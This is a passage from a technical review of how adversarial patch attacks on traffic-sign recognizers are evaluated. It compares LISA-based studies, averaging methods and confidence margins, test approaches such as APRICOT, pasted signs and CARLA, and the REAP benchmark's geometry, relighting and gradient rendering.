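The original LISA-CNN of 2017 used the 17 sign types with the most training examples. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* used 16 types, chosen for "best quality" to avoid both imbalance and very blurry images. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong et al., 2022) used the 16 most common types. Tadessa and colleagues kept all 47 types.

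| Study | Types kept | Images | Accuracy on unaltered signs | Signs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LISA-CNN | 17 most common | – | 91% | Real and printed signs |
| *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* | 16 of "best quality" | 4,657 | 98.69% | 40 stop signs in the main test |
| Yang and colleagues | 26 with over 40 images | 7,505 | 94.1% | 364 stop signs and 217 pedestrian crossing signs in the main tests |
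| Zhong and colleagues | 16 most common | 6,834 | 99.63% | All test signs that were bright enough |
| Tadessa and colleagues | All 47 | About 7,855 | 84.93% | All test signs |

The two sets with 16 types differ by more than 2,000 images and may not contain the same types. The signs attacked also differ. Zhong and colleagues removed images in which the sign was dark or already in shadow, which is sensible for an attack that casts shadows. The LISA success rates in their main table all correspond to whole numbers of signs out of 733, but a test set made from a fifth of the 6,834 images would contain 1,367. The filter therefore seems to have removed nearly half of the test images, and their 98.23% success rate applies only to well-lit signs.

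The number of types doesn't seem to explain the differences in accuracy in the table, because the network with 26 types was more accurate than the original with 17. Rare types can't explain most of the errors in the test with all 47 types either. Tadessa and colleagues kept each type's share the same in the training and test sets, so the 21 rarest types should make up about 4.5% of the test signs. Even if the network misclassified all of them, more than 10 of its 15 percentage points of error would come from the more common types. The short training is a more likely cause.

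Some papers reuse an earlier selection. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) uses the same 3,509 training images, 1,148 validation images and test on 40 stop signs as *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, to allow a fair comparison. Its results can be compared with that paper's, but not with a rate measured on 16 types chosen by another rule.

### Are rare types easier to attack?

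An attacker may start from a rare sign type or aim for one, and there is reason to expect opposite effects. An ideal classifier trained in the ordinary way weighs two things:

score of a type ∝ how well the image fits that type × how common the type was in training

If an image fits "stop" and "speed limit 55" equally well, an ideal classifier that follows LISA's class counts will favour "stop" by 910 to 1. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a stop sign classified as "speed limit 55", and easier to get a speed limit 55 sign classified as "stop". In general, signs of a rare type should be easy to get misclassified, while other signs should be hard to get classified as that type. But this is an inference from how an ideal classifier behaves, and a real network trained on two images of a type may respond to it unpredictably.

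Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured part of this effect on general image collections in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* ("long-tailed" means that a few classes have most of the images). They found that imbalance lowers both ordinary accuracy and robustness to attack, and they warn that some apparent gains in robustness disappear under a more reliable evaluation.

Adversarial training may not help rare classes. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that it left them even less robust than ordinary training did. *TAET* (2025), a paper on another defence for long-tailed data, gives results for each class under an existing defence. The three rarest classes did poorly, but so did a more common one. Some classes are evidently hard for reasons other than a lack of images, such as a close resemblance to another class.

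There is much less evidence from traffic signs. Yang and colleagues attacked 13 LISA types with their own method and report nearly perfect success on all of them, so common and rare types could hardly differ. A weaker attack in the same study made the network classify 47.5% of stop signs as "speed limit 45", but only 31.8% of pedestrian crossing signs as "speed limit 65". However, both starting types are very common and the targets also differed, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

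*Adversarial Universal Stickers* found that LISA-CNN most often misclassified signs with stickers as pedestrian crossing signs. The paper doesn't explain why, but the network may default to a common class when the evidence is poor, since LISA has 1,085 pedestrian crossing signs. Resemblance between signs also matters. When Zhong and colleagues cast shadows on "speed limit 25" and "speed limit 30" signs, the classifier usually labeled them "speed limit 35".

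The 2019 study by Eykholt and colleagues allows a comparison between targets. They altered 3,021 images of stop signs slightly across the whole picture, aiming in turn at eight types of blue German sign and at one class that combined yellow American signs. Dividing their counts by the number of attempts gives:

blue signs: 13,633 ÷ (8 × 3,021) ≈ 56%

yellow signs: 2,389 ÷ 3,021 ≈ 79%

The yellow class was easier to reach, although the researchers had created it because its individual sign types were rare. Combining the types made the class larger, so this result doesn't contradict the expectation about rare targets. The attacker could also succeed by imitating any of the many different signs in the class.

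A direct test would train one network on all of LISA's stop signs and another on only 40 of them, then attack both on the same held-out stop signs. Any difference would come from the number of training images, not the sign's colour or shape. None of these sign studies did this. REAP also reports differences between sign types, but those types differ in much more than frequency.

### Averages over signs and over types

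A success rate can give equal weight to every sign or to every sign type. The choice matters when an attack works much better on some types than on others, as Yang and colleagues found when they added patterns computed on LISA to German signs from GTSRB. The attack worked on 86.7% of 240 stop signs but on only 36.7% of 60 pedestrian crossing signs, which look quite different in Germany and the US.

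| Way of averaging | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over signs | (208 + 22) ÷ (240 + 60) | 76.7% |
| Over types | (86.7% + 36.7%) ÷ 2 | 61.7% |

The average over signs is 15 points higher because it includes four times as many stop signs. With LISA's full imbalance, the gap could be much larger. A classifier that labeled every image "stop" would be right on 23% of LISA's signs, but its accuracy averaged over the 47 types would be 2%. Tadessa and colleagues report only accuracy over signs, so their figures do not show whether the signs still classified correctly after an attack belonged to many types or only a few.

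If a test set contains sign types in the proportions a driver meets, the average over signs is the better estimate of how often an attack would work. LISA's proportions, however, come from particular drives in California, and removing types or dark images changes them further. The average over types is better for finding out whether a recognizer has a weak spot, but it counts a type with only a few test signs as much as one with hundreds, so a single sign can shift the result noticeably.

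*TAET* notes that researchers who study robustness on long-tailed data still mostly average over images, although those who study ordinary long-tailed recognition commonly average over classes. Zhong and colleagues also average over images, dividing the number of successes by the total number of test signs. Publishing the success rate and the number of signs for each sign type would let readers calculate either average.

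### Tests on a handful of signs

Studies often avoid the problem of averaging by attacking only one sign type, usually the stop sign. This makes the question clear but can make the test very small. If a success rate *p* comes from *n* independent signs, the margin of a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Signs tested | Margin around a measured 50% |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points |
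| 60 | ±13 points |
| 217 | ±7 points |
| 364 | ±5 points |
| 12,630 (GTSRB's whole test set) | ±1 point |

The 40 stop signs in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* are enough to establish its main result. After the longest attack, the undefended network recognized 25% of the signs, while one trained on images with adversarial rectangles recognized 90.5%. Chance could not plausibly produce such a gap. But the test is too small to rank methods with closer results. A network with a standard form of adversarial training recognized 42.5%, only seven signs more than the undefended one. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin of error on this 17.5-point difference is about 20 points. Both networks were tested on the same 40 signs, so a sign-by-sign comparison might be more conclusive, but the paper gives only the totals.

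A perfect score is also less informative on a small test. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* reports 100% accuracy on the same 40 stop signs before any attack. A network that misclassified 5% of all stop signs would still get all 40 right about one time in eight.

These calculations assume that every image shows a different sign. But the 60 German pedestrian crossing images probably show only two physical signs, and several of the 40 LISA stop sign images may be frames from the same video. If so, the true margins are wider than the formula gives, and one unusually easy or difficult sign can dominate the result.

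*Adversarial Universal Stickers* uses just three images, one each of a stop, yield and merge sign. The researchers tried every sticker position on them, chose the one that worked best and reported the result on the same images. This shows that a shared position exists for those three images, but not how often the stickers would work on other stop, yield or merge signs, because no images were held out for testing.

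### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy for class imbalance is to leave out rare sign types. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* explains that the usual choice of 16 types ensures each has enough training images. But drivers still encounter the omitted signs, and an attacker might prefer to make a network misread one of them. Using fewer types also leaves fewer possible wrong answers, which can change the attack's success rate.

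Tadessa and colleagues kept the proportion of each sign type the same in the training and test sets, which prevents a rare type from ending up mostly in one of them. This preserves the class imbalance in both sets, although they describe it as crucial for avoiding bias from that imbalance.

The 2019 study by Eykholt and colleagues combined several remedies:

- They merged LISA's training images with GTSRB's and treated signs that look the same in both countries, such as stop signs, as one type.
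- They pooled American warning and school signs into a yellow class, and American speed limits and "right lane must turn" into a class of white rectangles.
- They tripled the number of images in any class that still had fewer than 200, using randomly altered copies.

The result was a dataset of 44,121 images in 45 classes. Pooling solves the shortage by making the task easier. The network no longer has to tell a 25 mph limit from a 65 mph limit, so an attack that turns one into the other doesn't count as an error. Researchers also can't use this network to test the best-known sign attack, from "stop" to "speed limit 45", because it no longer has a separate class for "speed limit 45".

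The merged dataset is still mostly German, since GTSRB's training set alone has 39,209 images. The researchers report 97.51% accuracy on GTSRB's test set, which doesn't measure how well the network recognizes the American signs whose rarity led them to rebalance the data.

The researchers behind DARTS used altered copies to bring every sign type in their GTSRB classifier's training set to 2,000 images, 86,000 in total. They tilted images, varied brightness and colour, and flipped signs whose mirror image was also a valid sign, so a "turn right" sign could become an example of "turn left". This equalizes the number of images but not the number of physical signs. A type that began with 210 images still shows only seven signs, plus any added by flipping, and most of its 2,000 images are altered copies, while the most common types consist almost entirely of original photographs. If the network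 withstands tilted patches better on the rare types, the extra tilted copies may be the reason.

Altered copies can still improve robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) tested them on an artificially unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. Combining the copies with a training method that corrects for class frequencies raised robust accuracy by 6.66 points over an earlier defence for unbalanced data. The researchers had not expected this, because such copies had not brought the same benefit on balanced data. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* likewise found that adversarial training on a balanced dataset made rare classes more robust than training on the full unbalanced one. Both results make rebalancing worth trying on LISA, although the gain may not be the same,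 because a pedestrian crossing sign and a speed limit sign differ in simpler ways than a cat and a truck.

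## How can a sign attack be tested without printing thousands of signs?

None of the datasets described so far has adversarial patches on its signs, so researchers must add their own. The most direct way is to print a patch, stick it on a sign and photograph it. But this is slow, so most groups test only a few signs, which leaves a wide margin of error.

Researchers have four main ways to get more test images. They can share one large set of photographs of printed patches, paste drawings of attacked signs into photographs, simulate the whole street, or digitally add a patch to a real sign in a photograph.

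These methods differ in whether gradients can pass through the rendering step, which puts the patch into the image. Gradients measure how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's output. An attacker uses them to compute a strong patch, and a defender uses them to train a detector against such patches.

### Printed patches in real scenes

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) presented *APRICOT*, which they believe was the first public dataset of printed adversarial patches in everyday surroundings. It has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an object that is not there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase. The researchers computed one round and one square patch for each of ten object types against each of three detectors trained on COCO (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet).

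They printed the patches 10 inches (25 cm) wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers each took three patches to at least five public places and photographed the patches there with their phones from various distances and angles. The patch generally fills about 2% of the photograph, and the card is bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

The researchers counted a success when the detector reported an object with confidence above 30% that overlapped the patch. For comparison, they also pasted the same patches digitally into COCO photographs. The table shows how often the patches worked against the detector they were computed for.

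| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The printed patches worked much less often than the pasted ones, but size may be part of the reason, since the pasted patches were much larger, filling 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object for 7% of the pasted patches and 15% of the printed ones. Size can therefore explain the whole drop in how often that detector reported the chosen object. Among these smaller patches, the share reported as any object still fell from 80% for pasted patches to 41% for printed ones, though most of the printed patches were smaller even within this group.

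The "any object" rates also include errors that have little to do with the computed pattern. Detectors often reported pasted square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and a brightly coloured disc without an adversarial pattern might sometimes cause the same error.

APRICOT's patches are fixed, so a researcher can't use its photographs to test a new patch. The photographs test a new detector only on patches computed against other networks, which may be a weak test. For example, the printed Faster R-CNN patches never caused SSD to output the chosen object. If a new detector does well on APRICOT, it may be robust, or the old patches may not transfer to it.

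The dataset is more useful for testing methods that find patches. Braunegg's group trained a detector on digitally pasted patches, and it found the printed ones with an average precision of 94%. A detector trained on patches of random noise did equally well, so detection probably relied more on the patches' shape, colour and texture than on the adversarial pattern. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches for building defences that locate and remove them.

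APRICOT provides little evidence about sign attacks, however. Its ten object types do not include the stop sign, and its patches make a detector report objects that are not there, whereas most sign attacks make it miss or misclassify a real sign.

### Drawn signs pasted into photographs

A researcher who pastes a drawn sign into photographs can test any pattern on it. The simplest version puts the sign at a random place in the image, where it may float in the sky or lie across a car. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, developed a more careful version for attacks on stop signs. (This is a different group from the one behind TS-1M.)

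They searched the internet for photographs of stop signs and used a detector to find the box around each sign. They then estimated how far the sign was turned away from the camera:

angle = arccos(width of the box ÷ height of the box)

A stop sign is as wide as it is high, so a square box gives an angle of 0°, and a box half as wide as it is high gives 60°. The program scaled and tilted the drawn sign to match and put it in the real sign's place. If a photograph showed a road but no stop sign, the program placed the drawn sign beside the road at a random size and angle.

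The formula is sensitive to small errors. If a sign faces the camera and its box should measure 40×40 pixels, a box one pixel too narrow gives an angle of 13°. The formula also gives the same angle whether the sign is turned to the left or the right.

Zhao's group varied the brightness of the drawn sign at random instead of matching it to the lighting in the scene. This helps prepare a pattern for different conditions, but a single image may show a bright sign in a dark street.

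Gradients can pass through these steps, so the group used the pasted images to compute their attacks as well as to test them. Computing a pattern that hides a stop sign took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. Pasting also let them try many patch sizes before printing any patches. They tested each size on 10,000 images, and the success rate reached about 90% when the patch covered 20% of the sign and levelled off at around 97% at 25%.

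The group then compared pasted signs with filmed ones. They attached printed patterns to a real stop sign and recorded videos averaging about 900 frames. The table gives the share of outdoor images or frames in which the attack hid the sign.

| Detector and test | Pasted | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, sign without a pole | 94% | 81% |
| YOLO v3, sign without a pole | 87% | 76.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, sign on a pole | 74% | 67% |
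| YOLO v3, sign on a pole | 73% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN, on a pole, pattern computed on random backgrounds | 63% | 43% |
| YOLO v3, on a pole, pattern computed on random backgrounds | 53% | 31% |

The pasted test overstated the success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points but ranked the six cases in the same order as the filmed test. It was less reliable indoors, where it made Faster R-CNN look slightly easier to attack than YOLO v3, although Faster R-CNN was clearly harder to attack in the videos. All the results come from one type of sign, and the frames of a video are not independent.

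Detectors use a sign's pole as a clue. In outdoor filming, removing the pole raised the attack success rate against YOLO v3 by more than 23 points. A test that pastes signs without poles therefore makes attacks look stronger. Hingun and colleagues built a simple test of this kind, which places one drawn sign per class at a random position and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. Attack success rates were much higher on this test than on REAP.

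### Fully simulated streets

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator in which researchers can place cars, pedestrians and cameras in a virtual town. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that CARLA makes attacks more realistic than digitally inserting a patch into an image does. The patch is an object in the simulated scene, so it is subject to the same light, weather and camera processing as everything around it.

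In *CARLA-GeAR*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) built a tool that generates whole datasets this way. It covers four tasks, including object detection and estimating distance from a single image. In the later journal version, they tested ten situations, nine with patches on roadside billboards and one with a patch on the back of a truck. For each situation, the tool varies the camera's position and adds vehicles and pedestrians at random.

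The tool can regenerate the 50 images in each test set with a different patch, a random pattern or no patch. Everything else in the images stays the same, so any change in the detector's output comes from the patch. APRICOT lacks this control because its photographers did not also photograph each scene without the patch.

CARLA does not pass gradients back to the patch, so Nesti's group first generated images without a patch and recorded the exact positions of the camera and the billboard. They used these positions to project a digital patch onto the billboard in a way that allows gradients, computed the attack, and then loaded the finished patch into CARLA for the test. Generating 50 images took about eight minutes, not counting the much heavier computation of the patch.

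The group tried five kinds of weather and light, from clear noon to soft rain, and found little effect on the attacks. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on such images. Three methods for detecting patches worked well in most situations but poorly in three, including the one with the truck. A defence tested in only a few situations could therefore look much better than it is.

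The attacks barely changed mAP for object detection, although the researchers could see the effects in individual images. They partly blame the standard scores, because CARLA's labels can be too detailed and include partly hidden objects.

Simulation's main weakness is that its streets do not look quite real. Before the tests, Nesti and colleagues had to adjust three of their networks to CARLA's images, because networks trained on photographs performed worse on them. They acknowledge that this makes it uncertain whether their results apply to real streets.

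CARLA-GEAR's results also don't transfer directly to signs. Its billboard patches measure 3.7 by 7.4 metres, more than 400 times the area of a 10-inch sticker. CARLA-GEAR suggests that the billboards could stand in for road signs but does not test this.

Other CARLA studies have different targets. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) tests three attacks on three detectors, but only for vehicles. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts patches on pedestrians, rather than signs, to make a simulated car detect them as stop signs.

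### Digital patches on real photographed signs

REAP uses photos of real signs on real streets and simulates only the patch. For each of its 14,651 signs, it stores the adjustments that make a digital patch fit the sign's angle and lighting. Researchers can test any new patch on thousands of signs. The whole process is differentiable. The table compares REAP with the other three kinds of test.

| | Printed patches | Pasted signs | Simulated streets | Patches on photographed signs |
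|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | APRICOT | Zhao and colleagues | CARLA-GEAR | REAP |
| Real | Street or room, patch, camera | Background | Nothing | Street, sign, camera |
| Simulated | Nothing | Sign and patch | Everything | Patch |
| Scenes | 1,011 photographs | 10,000 test images | 10 situations, 50 test images each per patch | 8,433 photographs |
| Can test a new patch | No, only by printing and photographing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
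| Gradients pass through the rendering | No | Yes | Only through a separate projection | Yes |
| Main cost | Printing and 20 photographers | Finding suitable backgrounds | Building scenes, about 10 seconds per image | Checking every sign by hand once |
| Main source of error | Few patches, all computed against old detectors | Lighting, and how the sign fits the scene | Images that differ from real ones | Estimated lighting and assumed sign size |
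| Covers traffic signs | No | Stop signs | Not in the published tests | Yes, 100 types |

A researcher could use these tests at different stages of the same study, with REAP to compare many patches, a simulator to study a single drive toward a sign at known distances, and a few prints to check the most promising results. Pasted signs are useful for sign types that are rare in photographs.

### Newer benchmarks and what they cover

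*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, is the largest recent benchmark of patch defences, but it does not include traffic signs. It compares 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The attacks aim either to hide a person or to make a detector report one that isn't there. The 94,000 test images were made by applying each of 94 patches to 1,000 images.

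Not every attack was tried on every detector, which would have required 143 patches. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* shows that eight of the 13 attacks have a patch for each of the 11 detectors, while the other five have only six patches in total. Some of the attacks are also closely related, including three versions of one method.

Under the hiding attacks, the average precision for detecting people was about 31%, averaged over the detectors, and the best defence raised it to about 77%. The defence that located patches most accurately did not restore detection best, so Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring how well the detector finds the attacked object as well as how well the defence finds the patch. The same advice makes sense for signs, since a defence could find a sticker on a speed limit sign but remove the digits along with it.

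The benchmark also shows why a defence needs varied training patches. When the researchers retrained one defence on APRICOT, its score against an unfamiliar attack fell from 52% to 44%. Retraining it on their own dataset raised the score to 73%.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) studies where to put a patch on general photographs, with no separate test for signs. A patch covering about 1% of the image fooled a standard classifier on 19% of images when placed at random, but for 79% of images at least one position worked. As with per-instance attacks, the 79% figure is only an upper bound. Still, a sign test that always puts the patch in the same place may underestimate an attacker who can look for a better one.

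*AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs real places from photographs and tests patches in the reconstructions, aiming to combine the realism of photographs with the control of a simulator. For signs, this could allow a simulated drive towards a real junction, which neither APRICOT nor REAP offers.

A limited search found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 designed specifically for patches on traffic signs in street scenes. REAP is still the only test compared here that can put a new patch on thousands of real signs.

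## How does the REAP benchmark place a patch on a photographed sign?

For each photographed sign, REAP stores a type, a few reference points on the sign's edge and two numbers that describe the light on it. A program uses these to scale, tilt and shade any digital patch. Hingun and colleagues prepared this data for 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas. An algorithm proposed the values, and the researchers checked them and corrected errors by hand.

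The first version of the REAP paper, from December 2022, sorted the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. A version of the benchmark with 100 sign types followed in August 2023. It took the name REAP and the original became REAP-S, so results for "REAP" in the first paper are for REAP-S. The first paper also matched the light slightly differently.

### Choosing and labelling the signs

The signs in Vistas aren't labeled by type, so the researchers trained a classifier on MTSD and used it to label them. They cropped each MTSD sign with a 10% border, resized it to 128×128 pixels and trained ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image network, on the crops. It classified about 98% of MTSD's validation signs correctly. At that rate it would mislabel nearly 300 of the 14,651 Vistas signs, and perhaps more, because it wasn't trained on Vistas photographs.

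To find these errors, the researchers compared each predicted type with the sign's shape, which they had already verified for REAP-S. If the classifier had labelled an octagonal sign as a speed limit, for example, a program tried the classifier's next choices, as long as the classifier's confidence in them was above a threshold. The researchers inspected the signs that the program could not verify. Signs that still had no suitable label went into an "other" class, which does not count towards the scores.

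Comparing shapes can't reveal a 50 km/h sign mislabeled as 80 km/h, because both kinds of sign are round. More than half of the signs in the benchmark are round, so most of the remaining label errors are probably among them. If a detector reads a mislabeled sign correctly, the reading counts as a mistake. REAP-S avoids this problem because both speed limits belong to its "circle" class.

REAP has only 100 types because most of MTSD's other types had fewer than 10 examples in Vistas, and each type needs separate signs for computing the patch and testing it. The attacker gets five photographs per type in REAP and 50 per class in REAP-S. Hingun and colleagues note that REAP has slightly fewer signs than REAP-S because some signs belong to rarer types or could not be relabelled. The figure of 14,651 signs already appeared in the first paper, so it probably describes REAP-S.

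Even this larger set contains only about 8% of the 174,541 signs with public labels in Vistas. The researchers left out direction signs, for example, because they have no standard size. They do not report how many signs they excluded for each reason, so it is unclear whether the remaining signs are easier or harder to detect than those on a typical street.

### Patch sizes in inches

REAP's small patch is 10×10 inches (25×25 cm), its medium patch is 10×20 inches, and its large patch consists of two 10×20-inch rectangles. The program draws them to scale using the one sign size that the researchers assumed for each REAP-S class.

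| REAP-S class | Assumed width × height | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 750 × 750 mm | 7,971 |
| Triangle | 900 × 789 mm | 636 |
| Upside-down triangle | 1220 × 1072 mm | 824 |
| Small diamond | 600 × 600 mm | 317 |
| Large diamond | 915 × 915 mm | 1,435 |
| Square | 600 × 600 mm | 1,075 |
| Small rectangle | 458 × 610 mm | 715 |
| Medium rectangle | 762 × 915 mm | 544 |
| Large rectangle | 915 × 1220 mm | 361 |
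| Pentagon | 915 × 915 mm | 133 |
| Octagon | 915 × 915 mm | 637 |

(The counts add up to 14,648, three fewer than the total in the paper.)

"Small" and "large" refer to the standard size for that type of sign, not to its size in the photograph. A large diamond far from the camera may cover fewer pixels than a small one nearby.

With these dimensions, the small patch covers about 6% of a large rectangle, 9% of an octagon, 15% of a circle and 23% of a small rectangle. The large patch has four times the area, so it covers about 37% of an octagon. If patches covered the same share of every sign, an attacker would need a different sticker size for each class.

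The assumed sizes follow a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guideline that specifies larger signs for faster roads. Hingun's group chose the "expressway" sizes. The table uses the dimensions in FHWA's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs* to show how much of each sign a 10-inch square patch would cover on two kinds of road.

| Sign | Size on a conventional road | Size on an expressway | Covered, conventional road | Covered, expressway |
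|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30 × 30 in | 36 × 36 in | 13% | 9% |
| Yield | 36 in per side | 48 in per side | 18% | 10% |
| Speed limit (mph) | 24 × 30 in | 36 × 48 in | 14% | 6% |

Most Vistas images come from urban roads and sidewalks, where the smaller signs are probably more common. On these signs, REAP draws the patch too small, which probably makes attacks look weaker than they would with a real 10-inch sticker.

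REAP can also draw a patch too large. Vistas has photographs from all over the world, and the US guideline is a poor source for the size of round signs, since most US regulatory signs are rectangular. The motorway speed sign in the Swedish road images is 90 cm wide, while the circle in REAP-S is 75 cm wide. A 10-inch patch would cover 10% of the Swedish sign, but REAP draws it large enough to cover 15%.

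### Fitting the patch to the sign's angle

The program works out how a sign is turned from its outline in Vistas:

1. It traces the edge of the outlined area.
2. It computes the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take around that edge. This fills in notches, such as those left by a branch in front of the sign, but it can't restore a hidden corner.
3. It fits an ellipse to the hull, because a round sign looks like an ellipse from the side. If the ellipse fits badly, it fits a polygon instead.
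4. It compares the fitted shape with the classifier's label. An octagon labelled as a circle, for example, goes to a person for inspection.

The program then picks four keypoints, which are points whose positions it knows both in the photograph and on a front-facing drawing of the sign. For a polygon these are four of its corners, and for a round sign they are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

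The keypoints determine a perspective transform. If (*u*, *v*) is a point on the drawing, its position (*x*, *y*) in the photograph is:

*x* = (*au* + *bv* + *c*) ÷ (*gu* + *hv* + 1)

*y* = (*du* + *ev* + *f*) ÷ (*gu* + *hv* + 1)

The eight values *a* to *h* are unknown. Each keypoint gives two equations, one for *x* and one for *y*, so four keypoints are enough to solve for all eight. The division makes the near side of a tilted sign larger than the far side.

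A triangular sign has only three corners, which give six equations. The program therefore sets *g* and *h* to zero and solves for the other six unknowns. The result is an affine transform, which can stretch, rotate and slant the patch but keeps its opposite edges parallel.

Round signs also effectively get an affine transform, although the paper calls it a perspective transform. The ends of an ellipse's two axes form a parallelogram, and the matching points on the drawn circle form a square. The only perspective transform that maps a square onto a parallelogram with matching corners is affine, so *g* and *h* are zero. Circles and triangles make up about 64% of REAP-S. Only the remaining signs, and any circles whose keypoints the researchers moved by hand, get a full perspective transform.

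This usually makes little difference. If a sign 90 cm wide is 15 metres away and turned by 45°, its near edge looks about 4% taller than its far edge, or two pixels on a sign 50 pixels high. The direction of the axes could cause a larger error. A round sign seen from the front is almost a perfect circle, so a small error in its outline can change the direction of the long axis and rotate the patch. The researchers' manual check may have caught such cases.

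### Matching the light

A bright digital patch on a sign in deep shade would look like a lamp. REAP therefore adjusts every pixel value in the patch, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness):

relit patch = α*P* + β

*P* is the original patch, α sets its contrast and β sets its brightness. The program calculates α and β from a single list of the red, green and blue values of all the pixels in the photographed sign. β is the list's 20th percentile, the value that a fifth of the list falls below, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles.

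Suppose the 20th percentile is 0.15 and the 80th is 0.65. Then β is 0.15 and α is 0.50:

| Colour in the patch | Red, green and blue before | Red, green and blue after |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Medium grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 0.65, 0.15, 0.15 |

The patch loses half its contrast, and the pure red becomes duller. A printed patch loses the same contrast on a real street, because printed white can't be brighter than the light falling on it, and haze or reflections lighten printed black.

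Using the sign's darkest and brightest values instead of percentiles would let a few noisy pixels at 0 and 1 set α to 1 and β to 0, which would leave the patch unchanged. The first version of the paper used the 10th and 90th percentiles.

All three colours share the same α and β because adjusting each colour separately could change the patch's hue completely. But sharing them means the patch doesn't take on the tint of the light. Under an orange street lamp, the sign turns orange but the white parts of the patch stay grey.

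The formula can also fail on a sign that is mostly one colour. Suppose black text covers 15% of a white sign, and the white surface has values between 0.76 and 0.82. Both percentiles then fall within the white surface, so α is at most 0.06. Every colour in the patch becomes nearly the same pale grey, which removes almost all of the attack's pattern, although a camera would record a real sticker there as clearly as the black text.

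### Blending the patch into the photograph

The attacker also supplies a mask, an image the size of the drawn sign that is 1 where the patch covers the sign and 0 elsewhere. The program relights the patch, applies the same geometric transform to the patch and the mask, and combines them with the photograph, as Hingun and colleagues show on their conference poster. In their equation, *X* is the original photograph, *M* the mask, *t*<sub>l</sub> the relighting and *t*<sub>g</sub> the geometric transform:

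*X′* = *t*<sub>g</sub>(*M*) ⊙ *t*<sub>g</sub>(*t*<sub>l</sub>(*P*)) + (1 − *t*<sub>g</sub>(*M*)) ⊙ *X*

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The new photograph *X′* shows the patch where the transformed mask is 1 and the original photograph where it is 0.

At the edge of the patch, the transformed mask has values between 0 and 1 because the program calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest original ones. Suppose the mask is 0.4 at an edge pixel, the relit patch is 0.65 and the sign behind it is 0.25. The resulting pixel value is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.41. A camera blends edges in a similar way when one of its pixels covers both the sticker and the sign.

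REAP averages only four pixels of the drawn sign for each pixel in the photograph, so a small patch may keep fine detail that a real photograph would lose. The drawn sign measures 64×64 pixels by default. If the photographed sign is 16 pixels wide, each of its pixels corresponds to 16 pixels on the drawing, and a camera would blend all 16.

### Why gradients must pass through

Each pixel in the new photograph is a fixed weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant. The geometry and the light do not depend on the patch, so a researcher can calculate exactly how a small change in the patch affects the photograph, and from there the detector's output. For one patch pixel *j*, the effect is:

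effect of *j* = α × the sum over all photograph pixels *i* of (*m*<sub>i</sub> × *w*<sub>ij</sub> × *g*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the transformed mask at pixel *i*, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of patch pixel *j* in pixel *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the detector's output responds to pixel *i*. The attacker calculates each patch pixel's effect on that output, averages it over the training photographs, adjusts the patch slightly and repeats this up to 1,000 times.

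The attacker has less influence on signs with a smaller α. If α is 0.5, for example, any change to the patch's pixel values is halved in the photograph. A per-class patch must work on signs with many different values of α, so the well-lit signs, where α is larger, tend to influence its design more.

Without these gradients, an attacker would have to compute the patch on a simpler rendering and hope it still worked, or try changes and observe the detector's outputs, which usually takes far more computation.

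The rendering is fast enough for large tests. With one Nvidia V100 graphics card and six processor cores, Hingun's group processed one to two 1536×2048-pixel photographs per second, including running the detector. A complete evaluation took about five hours or less, not counting the time needed to compute the patches.

### The realism test

To see how closely a rendered patch resembles a real one, the researchers photographed 11 real signs, one from each REAP-S class, in four scenes with different light. They photographed each sign with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. They then rendered the same patch onto the unpatched photograph in each pair and compared it with the printed one.

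The REAP paper measures geometric error as the distance between the corners of the rendered patch and those of the real one, and lighting error as the difference in their pixel values. The table gives the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily than small ones, averaged over the 44 pairs. The last column shows how much this error varied between pairs. The paper gives no unit for the corner error, but it is presumably pixels.

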